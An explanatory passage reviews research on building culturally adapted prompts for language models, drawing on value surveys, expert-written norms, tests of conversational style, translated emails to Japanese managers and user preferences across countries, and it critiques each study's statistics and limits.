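A mixed design can start with international survey questions and adapt them to a particular country. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) chose questions for Sri Lanka from the WVS, Hofstede's questionnaire and the Political Compass, an online test of political views, and filtered them for local relevance. A language model then suggested values that the international questionnaires had missed. The resulting survey has 41 main questions on 51 values, in Sinhala, Tamil and English.

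Over 30 days, 205 volunteers answered online, and the researchers kept the 40 values that more than half of them endorsed. Even for a random sample of this size, the usual margin of error is about 7 percentage points for a share near one half, so a value with 52 per cent support could easily have fallen below the cut-off. The respondents were also self-selected, and some ethnic and religious groups were small. The design gains local relevance but loses much of what makes the WVS valuable, namely its sampling and comparability.

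The team used the 40 values to create training examples from Sri Lankan news and a test of 1,000 questions. Each question gives two statements, and the model has to decide whether one, both or neither is justifiable.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, full training | 61.0% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 64.5% | 73.6% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 73.4% | 56.9% |

The gains do not show that the models learned Sri Lankan values. Before training, the smaller Qwen model gave unusable answers 18 per cent of the time. If it had been as accurate on those questions as on the rest, it would have scored about 75 per cent, so better formatting could explain about half of its gain. The training also included 50,000 general examples in Sinhala, and the researchers report no version trained on those alone. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3 per cent without this training.

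This may be because the values include determination, health and generosity, which people in most countries would endorse. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. Mentioning Sri Lanka in the prompt made little difference. Filtering for relevance removes questions that make no sense locally, but it doesn't identify what is distinctive about a country. A majority threshold also tends to favour values that are popular everywhere.

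The method could still be useful with different questions. A team that can recruit 205 Sri Lankans to answer questions about values could ask them how they would tell a manager that a schedule will fail, and how they expect others to do it. Such a small survey wouldn't give exact national percentages for each answer, but it would at least measure conversational norms directly.

### Models draft, people correct

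Another mixed design uses a model to write norms and people from the culture to correct them. *Multi-Cultural Norm Base* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2024) did not include the human correction. It used GPT-3.5 to write 155,929 norms for six cultures, based on descriptions of situations that included the speakers' ages, relationship and relative power. It then used the same model to filter out norms that the model classified as incorrect.

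Native raters gave a sample of these norms an average correctness score of 3.83 out of 5. The norms were often too general because the model had left out some details of the situation. British norms scored lowest, at 3.16, and Afghan norms scored 4.02. A model trained largely on English text is unlikely to be more accurate about Afghanistan than about Britain, so the British raters may have been stricter, or more likely to object to a generalisation about themselves.

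Pujari and Goldwasser (2024), in *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, gave people a larger part. They worked with about 23,000 Chinese conversations, many of them from television scripts, in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 reads a conversation and describes the norms that apply and any violations.
2. An algorithm groups similar descriptions. Annotators who know the culture choose five to ten that express the same idea and write a structured entry for it.
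3. The algorithm assigns more descriptions to that entry, and the annotators mark good and bad matches.
4. The algorithm sorts the descriptions again, and the annotators look for further norms among those left over.

This produced 35 general norms, which covered 64 per cent of about 67,000 descriptions. A few annotators could therefore organise far more material than they could have read in full.

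Native annotators checked 726 norm descriptions and found that 19 per cent were irrelevant to their conversation, a share that fell to 11.6 per cent after a group of AI agents filtered them. The model correctly judged whether somebody had violated a norm in only 60 per cent of cases before filtering and 66 per cent after. It was evidently better at drafting plausible norms than at recognising violations of them. Adding the results to the input raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 1 to 6 points on six tests of identifying emotions, sentiment and the purpose of an utterance. These tests measure how well a model understands a conversation, so they don't show whether it would reply more appropriately.

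People who correct drafts may also accept them too readily. *VideoNorms* (2025) tried to prevent this by having three annotators check every item and explicitly confirm their agreement whenever they made no change. In *NormViz*, annotators labelled images freely instead of approving a proposed label, so they could overrule the intended answer. Neither procedure helps much with norms the model never drafted, which is a serious gap for less documented cultures, where models are most likely to leave things out.

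These projects can also involve very few people. Four Korean and two Chinese graduate students rated the models' replies for *NormGenesis* (2025), a collection of model-generated dialogues refined by human experts. The students agreed well with one another, but people of similar age and education may share views that older managers don't.

### A prompt that uses both sources

A developer could use expert text to determine a norm's form (what people do or say) and survey data to determine its strength (how widely people hold it). In a simple precedent, *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025), students from each country assigned norms to Hofstede's dimensions and graded each norm's intensity as low, medium or high according to the country's score. This is quick, but any two norms on the same dimension get the same grade, even if far more people follow one than the other.

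A survey question about the specific expectation would be better. If the employee who needs to warn a manager about the schedule works in Seoul, the Cultural Atlas can describe the form the warning is expected to take. The nearest question for measuring how strong that expectation is would probably be the Asian Barometer's statement that people should not insist on an opinion when their co-workers disagree. The percentages in this example are invented.

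| Part | Text in the prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Form | "South Koreans often understate disagreement and seldom give a flat 'no'." | Cultural Atlas |
| People and setting | "This may apply when an employee disagrees with a manager at work." | Developer, from the profile |
| Strength | "In a national survey, 70 per cent agreed that people should not insist on an opinion when co-workers disagree; 30 per cent did not agree." | Asian Barometer |
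| Limits | "The survey question was about co-workers, not managers. What the user says about this manager takes priority. Ignore this norm if the request involves no disagreement." | Developer |

The second row follows Pujari and Goldwasser's structure. Their entry on respect for authority lists where the norm applies, who should show respect, who should receive it and what counts as a violation. The developer can reuse these headings but not the content, because the content came from Chinese conversations.

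With this prompt, an assistant might write, "Could we look at the delivery dates again? Testing may need more time than the plan allows." Because 30 per cent of respondents disagreed, it could also offer a more direct version. If respondents were more evenly split, it should ask the employee what this manager prefers. The indirect wording would come from the expert text, and the survey would affect only how confidently the assistant used that wording.

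Adding a survey number to an expert-written norm works only if both concern much the same behaviour. The WVS question about greater respect for authority, for example, would make deference look strong in Australia and almost absent in Japan. If no survey question covers similar behaviour, giving the expert's norm without a number is safer than adding an irrelevant one.

Even careful researchers find it harder to connect a norm to a value than to document the norm. *The Culture Within* (2026) records separate evidence for each. Three annotators rated a sample of its records on a five-point scale and gave 4 or 5 in 95.7 per cent of judgements about the norm but in 86.3 per cent of those about the value. Keeping survey data and expert-written norms on separate lines of the prompt similarly lets a reviewer from the country reject a survey percentage and keep the custom.

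If a model condenses the parts into one sentence, the developer should check what information the sentence keeps. Zhang and colleagues used a model to evaluate whether NORMCRAFT's norms kept the right person, action, conditions and exceptions. For the Seoul prompt, the most likely error is a sentence such as "70 per cent of South Koreans never contradict their manager", which neither source supports.

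## Do these norms tell a model how to talk to its own user?

The prompt for the employee in Seoul would help a model write to a manager on the employee's behalf. It wouldn't tell the model how to speak to the employee, who may want a blunt or gentle opinion of the draft. Norms about how people treat each other are clearly relevant to writing for the employee, and researchers have tested models on this task with actual replies and emails. The same norms are much less clearly relevant to how the model should speak to the employee.

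### Choosing a reply for a country and a relationship

In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) built a test of conversational style. With the help of four professors who study culture and communication, they chose six situations in which the best reply differs between cultures, such as offering food, giving critical feedback and talking about one's achievements. They produced 48 short conversations by combining each situation with eight relationships: strangers, neighbours, friends, coworkers, boss and employee, husband and wife, parent and child, and grandparent and grandchild.

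Each conversation has a fixed first line and five possible replies that make the same point in different styles. In one, an employee asks what the boss thinks of a slide deck. The mildest reply suggests the deck might benefit from less text, while the harshest calls it "horribly text-cluttered". OpenAI's o3 model wrote the conversations, and the researchers checked all 240 replies and edited about 30.

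Twenty-four raters, three from each of eight countries, chose the most appropriate reply for the culture they grew up in. Since people from one country can reasonably disagree, the researchers calculated an accepted range for each conversation instead of looking for a single right answer:

accepted range = mean ± 0.674 × standard deviation

If people's choices follow a bell curve, this range covers the middle half of them. Suppose three raters choose replies 1, 2 and 4. The mean is 2.33 and the standard deviation is 1.53, so the range runs from 1.30 to 3.36. These limits round to 1 and 3, so a model counts as right if it picks reply 1, 2 or 3.

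This example also shows the weakness of having three raters per country. Reply 3 counts as correct although nobody chose it, while reply 4, which one of the three raters chose, counts as wrong. A model that guessed at random would be right 60 per cent of the time. If the raters had chosen 2, 3 and 3, only two replies would count as correct, and the same model would be right 40 per cent of the time. The test is therefore easier for countries whose raters disagree, and the published results include no score for guessing.

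The researchers gave five models the country, situation, relationship, first line and five replies. The table shows how often the models chose a reply within the accepted range, with averages calculated from their individual scores.

| Country | Average of five models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 64% | 56–71% |
| Netherlands | 64% | 56–73% |
| Nigeria | 59% | 54–60% |
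| China | 56% | 48–65% |
| Mexico | 56% | 46–67% |
| South Korea | 52% | 48–56% |
| Japan | 52% | 46–60% |
| India | 49% | 44–54% |

Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models adapt best to Western norms. That is plausible, since other tests have often found the same leaning, but this test is weak evidence for it. With 48 conversations per country, each model's score for a country has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the small number of raters adds more uncertainty. The scores for India, Japan and South Korea may be close to chance. The models, which date from 2025 or earlier, also received no written norms, so the results don't show whether norms would have helped.

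The raters' choices are more informative about what a norm should contain, because the preferred style depended on the relationship as well as the country. Indian raters favoured more gratitude at work than within the family, where people are more likely to expect help. The researchers connect this with a strong sense of duty in Indian families. American raters preferred more self-disclosure than any other group, especially outside the family, while Nigerian raters favoured insistent offers of food and gifts in every relationship. A model following a norm such as "Indians express gratitude" could therefore sound natural in an office but oddly formal at home. Three raters can't establish this for a whole country, but politeness theory would also predict differences between relationships.

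The test is of limited use for the message to the manager because its feedback conversation has a boss criticising an employee, rather than an employee criticising a boss. All the replies are also in English, so the test leaves out choices such as Korean verb endings.

### An email to a Japanese manager

A study of translated emails, *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, uses messages much more like the one about the delivery schedule. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) asked American employees of a technology company to write five fictional emails from a subordinate to a supervisor. In these emails, the subordinate disagrees with an unrealistic timeline, asks for a deadline extension, declines an event outside working hours, apologises for incorrect data and thanks the supervisor for approving a proposal.

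GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese with three different prompts:

- The plain prompt asked only for a translation.
- The audience prompt told the model to act as a translator who knows Japanese business etiquette, said that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite and respectful tone.
- The etiquette prompt added written norms, for example that people address superiors by surname and job title, open with a set phrase, avoid direct refusals and apologise more often when imposing on a superior.

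A Japanese speaker trained by Tenzer coded the language of the translations, and the two interpreted the results together. Fifty other Japanese speakers then rated every translation from 1 to 7 for how appropriate it was and how willing they would be to comply with the request. The counts below are totals over the five emails.

| | English original | Plain prompt | Audience prompt | Etiquette prompt |
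|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of a surname | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Uses of a job title | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Softening words and constructions | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Words that strengthen apologies, thanks and the like | 7 | 7 | 15 | 13 |
| Apologies placed before the main point | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Appropriateness, average rating | – | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Willingness to comply, average rating | – | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

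Formality changed most clearly. The plain translations kept first names and added a respectful suffix such as *-san*, the audience prompt produced surnames, and the etiquette prompt added job titles. Directness hardly changed, even though the etiquette prompt described Japanese communication as often indirect. Softening took different forms but didn't rise steadily. The English emails used phrases such as "I believe", while the Japanese translations used respectful grammatical forms and, especially with the etiquette prompt, mentions of the writer's shortcomings.

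Those expressions can change a message's meaning. In the English request for an extension, the employee explains that somebody else's dashboard is out of date. With the etiquette prompt, the translation adds a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". Japanese readers may recognise this as ordinary modesty, but an employee who can't read Japanese would not know that they were now admitting a mistake. An assistant that follows cultural norms should tell its user about additions like this.

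Readers preferred both culturally adapted versions to the plain translations. The etiquette prompt scored 0.11 points higher than the audience prompt, but neither this gain nor its gain in willingness to comply was statistically significant. The margin of error on the 0.11 is about 0.14 points, so the true benefit of the written norms could be anywhere from nothing to a quarter of a point. The audience prompt was also a strong baseline, because it asked for politeness and mentioned business etiquette as well as naming the reader's country.

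This is some of the most direct evidence on whether written norms improve a message to a manager, but it covers only five emails, one pair of languages, and one model that newer ones have since surpassed. Tenzer and colleagues expect fuller instructions to matter more for languages and cultures that are rare in a model's training data, but they didn't test this. Managers in real offices could also react differently, because the study's readers gave opinions about emails from an imaginary sender, and 41 of the 50 readers were women.

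The researchers drafted the norms in the etiquette prompt with specialists in Japanese business communication. The most specific norms, about names and titles, visibly changed the emails. The prompt also described Japan as "high-context, high power-distance, and collectivist", which is much closer to what a values survey could supply. That description was supposed to encourage indirectness, but the emails barely became more indirect. The counts are too small to prove that specific norms work better than general ones, but the results from NormAd's stories also suggest that they do.

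### Norms among people and human–AI norms

In both studies, the model helps one person speak to another. *Cultural Compass* separates norms between people from human–AI norms, which concern how an AI system should behave towards its user. The Egyptian custom of leaving a little food on the plate belongs only to the first group, because a model can give a guest bad advice about the custom but cannot break it. A Canadian norm against discussing wealth, relationships or politics uninvited belongs to both groups, because a model could encourage a user to pry or could pry itself.

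Even when a norm applies to both people and AI systems, people may expect an AI to follow it more or less closely than a person would. *Cultural Compass* cites research in which people cared less about reciprocity with AI systems than with other people, and argues that they may expect more deference from an AI. These expectations may also change as AI systems become more capable and more familiar.

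None of the eight relationships in Havaldar and colleagues' test is between a user and an assistant, so a developer who wants to apply norms among people to an assistant has to decide which relationship it resembles. If the Indian raters' preferences are typical, an assistant treated as a coworker should thank its user for help, while one treated as family could take help for granted. Users may disagree about whether their assistant is more like a secretary, a teacher or a stranger.

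Some ways of speaking are awkward whatever the assistant's role. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that replies to a Korean user with a casual version of "Good question!" The sentence is grammatical, but it copies an English conversational habit and uses a verb ending that suits close friends. The paper also mentions that Korean emails to superiors often begin with a remark about the season or the weather. A model might know this email custom and still address its own user too casually.

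*Cultural Compass* describes a four-step test that keeps the two kinds of norm apart:

1. For each norm, a model writes 40 prompts. They combine four kinds of request, such as asking for a recommendation or an explanation, with five scenarios, and each prompt comes in one version that names the country and one that doesn't. In some scenarios, the user is breaking a norm among people or needs to know about one. In others, the prompt tempts the AI to break a norm itself or requires it to follow one. The fifth scenario has nothing to do with the norm.
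2. The model under test replies.
3. A second model, acting as judge, picks out the norms that are relevant to the prompt.
4. A judge model decides whether the reply breaks them. For norms among people, this means encouraging the user to break one. For human–AI norms, it means that the reply itself breaks one.

The researchers tried this with the norms in NormAd and three models. The table gives the share of replies with a violation.

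| Model | Among people, country not named | Among people, country named | Human–AI, country not named | Human–AI, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country improved Gemini's advice about other people but had almost no effect on how well it followed the country's norms with its own user. It did not help the other two models, and Claude's advice got slightly worse. The three models broke fewer norms for countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea.

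These rates are weak evidence about current systems, because the researchers collected the replies in May and June 2025 and newer models have replaced all three. Each rate also comes from a single run, and nobody compared the judge models' decisions with those of human experts.

The human–AI figures have a more basic problem, which is that no user confirmed the norms behind them. NormAd's norms are about how people should treat each other, and a judge model selected which of them should also govern a chatbot's tone and style. A violation in the last two columns therefore means that a reply broke a human custom that a model had classified as relevant to chatbots. *Cultural Compass* acknowledges that existing collections contain few human–AI norms, and writing more would require asking users.

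### What people want from an AI

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China what they wanted from AI, though they didn't ask about chatbots. Participants each imagined a future AI for one of six purposes, such as running a home, helping a team or teaching. They rated how important it was to control the AI and to feel connected with it, and chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI.

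The researchers started from a theory about how people see themselves. Where people see themselves mainly as independent individuals who act on their surroundings, they should want an AI they can control. Where people see themselves as part of their surroundings and influenced by them, they should be more open to an AI with some influence of its own.

| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
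|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over the AI (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection with the AI (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer an AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer one that takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| Prefer one that behaves differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |

The results mostly fit the theory, but part of the difference in ratings for control could come from how people use rating scales. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a scale more than Americans did. That habit would pull the Chinese rating for control down towards 3. It couldn't explain the rating for connection, where the Chinese average is further from the middle than the European American one.

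The two American groups also differed clearly on connection, by 0.52 points, compared with 1.20 between European Americans and Chinese participants. A single norm for "American users" would hide this difference. The samples were small and didn't represent either country. They also differed in age, sex and income, although the group differences remained after the researchers controlled for these. Ge and colleagues also say they don't know whether stated preferences predict how people interact with real systems.

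Social media posts give a similar picture of the two countries. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) compared about a million posts and found that Chinese users tended to treat conversational agents as a source of enjoyment and wrote about them positively. Americans tended to see them as tools and had mixed feelings about them. In both countries, people who saw an agent as warm felt more positive about it.

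For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 3,500 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food. In a first study with 1,100 of them, people in Indonesia, India, Brazil and three other countries found the chatbot more humanlike than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did. Participants mostly explained their impressions by mentioning features of the conversation, such as how well it flowed and whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and hardly anyone mentioned consciousness or a soul.

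In the second study, 2,400 people in six countries each talked to one of four versions of the chatbot. The researchers varied two things:

- Presentation: the more humanlike version had a human name and icon, used informal language and emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The other was neutral and consistent.
- Sociability: one version was warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other was factual and kept to the task.

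Across all six countries combined, the most humanlike version got people to write more but did not increase their trust, which the researchers measured partly with a game in which people entrusted points to the chatbot. In Brazil, though, humanlike design increased people's desire to use the chatbot again, their stated trust in it and how much they saw it as a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike presentation but little warmth lowered all three.

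The Japanese result is a reason not to derive human–AI norms from a country's general culture. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that Japanese people reacted badly to a humanlike machine, although researchers often suggest, as they mention, that Japanese people should be open to such machines because of religious traditions that attribute spirit to objects. An ordinary norm among people might have predicted the reaction better, since a stranger who uses casual Japanese can seem rude. But the experiment changed the name, icon, tone and timing together, so we can't tell which of them people disliked.

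The country results are also exploratory. Each version had only about 100 users per country. Six countries, three comparisons and six outcomes give 108 estimates, and about five of these would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. The study gives good reason to doubt that one chatbot personality suits everybody, but it is too early to put an instruction like "be informal with Brazilians" into a prompt.

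### Users who never state their culture

Most people who ask an assistant a question don't state their nationality or which of their country's customs they follow. They may reveal some of this in earlier conversations, for example by mentioning that they leave decisions to older relatives. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola et al., 2026) tested whether models detect such hints and use them when answering health questions.

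They took norms for six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese) from health profiles by Mosaica, the organisation behind the Cultural Atlas. They created ten simulated users for each culture and decided at random which of its values each user held. Each value a user held counted as +1 and each one they rejected as −1, and the average determined whether the user followed a norm.

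For example, the Afghan profile contains the norm that a patient may hesitate to ask questions. The researchers linked it to two values, respect for authority and a concern for politeness and harmony. A user who holds both values averages +1 and follows the norm, one who holds the first but rejects the second averages 0 and is neutral, and one who rejects both averages −1 and avoids it. The test can therefore include people who share a background but not all of its customs.

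Each simulated user had 18 earlier conversations with an assistant that hinted at these preferences without naming the culture. The models then answered 52 health questions from online forums. GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist of recommendations for each user and judged how many each reply met. The table shows the percentage met for two of the five models.

| What the model received | GPT-5.2, norms the user follows | GPT-5.2, norms the user avoids | Gemini 2.5 Pro, norms the user follows | Gemini 2.5 Pro, norms the user avoids |
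|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.5 | 47.3 | 2.1 | 38.2 |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5 | 51.7 | 4.9 | 45.3 |
| Earlier conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3 | 52.5 | 10.5 | 46.9 |
| The user's norms stated outright | 22.2 | 50.9 | 26.7 | 39.4 |

The models scored much higher for users who avoid their culture's norms, mostly because ordinary advice already suits somebody who rejects the custom. GPT-5.2 met 47.3 per cent of those users' recommendations even when it knew nothing about them (first row). The earlier conversations added only a few points for either group.

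The last row matters more to anyone who writes norm prompts. Stating the norms raised GPT-5.2's result for norms the user follows from 6.5 to 22.2 per cent, so the models had missed much of what the conversations implied. But even when given the norms, both models left out most of the accommodations on the checklist.

The checklists probably make the models look worse than they are. The simulated Chinese users followed nearly eight norms on average and avoided nearly eight more, so a perfect answer to one question must meet about sixteen recommendations, while a sensible doctor would address a few. The judge agreed with two human annotators in 62 and 64 per cent of cases, while the annotators agreed with each other in 74 per cent. GPT-5.2 also wrote the users' earlier conversations and was one of the models tested. The large gap between the two kinds of norm is probably real, but the exact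 percentages are not reliable.

Some of the hints were only stylistic, such as reluctance to discuss reproductive health. For the Afghan and Nepali users, models adapted to these communication norms more often than to practical norms that users had mentioned openly, though mainly when the user avoided the norm. This is a little encouraging for a writing assistant, which sees much of its user's style.

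### What developers allow local norms to change

A company that adapts its assistant to local norms also has to decide how far to adapt it. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, bars localisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products from overriding any principle above the "guideline" level, except where the law requires it. Guidelines, the document's lowest level, are defaults that the context of a conversation can change.

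OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* says that the rules in the *Model Spec* apply wherever the company's models are used and limit what can change from place to place. The company is also exploring pilot projects with several countries and promises to be open about the changes it makes.

Under such a policy, an assistant can easily adopt local greetings, titles and verb endings, but indirectness is harder. Tenzer and colleagues describe a Japanese employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by five and replies, "It is possible." A Japanese colleague may well understand this as a probable no. But a similar hint from an assistant could be dangerous if a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. In the same list of principles, OpenAI commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. The assistant can word the warning gently, but the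 user has to be able to recognise it as one.

The policy limits what local norms can change but does not specify which norms an assistant should adopt. Tenzer and colleagues suggest leaving more of that choice to users, through a visible setting such as "Japanese workplace" instead of a hidden default. An employee could then choose formal Japanese manners for messages to a manager and still ask the assistant for blunt comments on the drafts.
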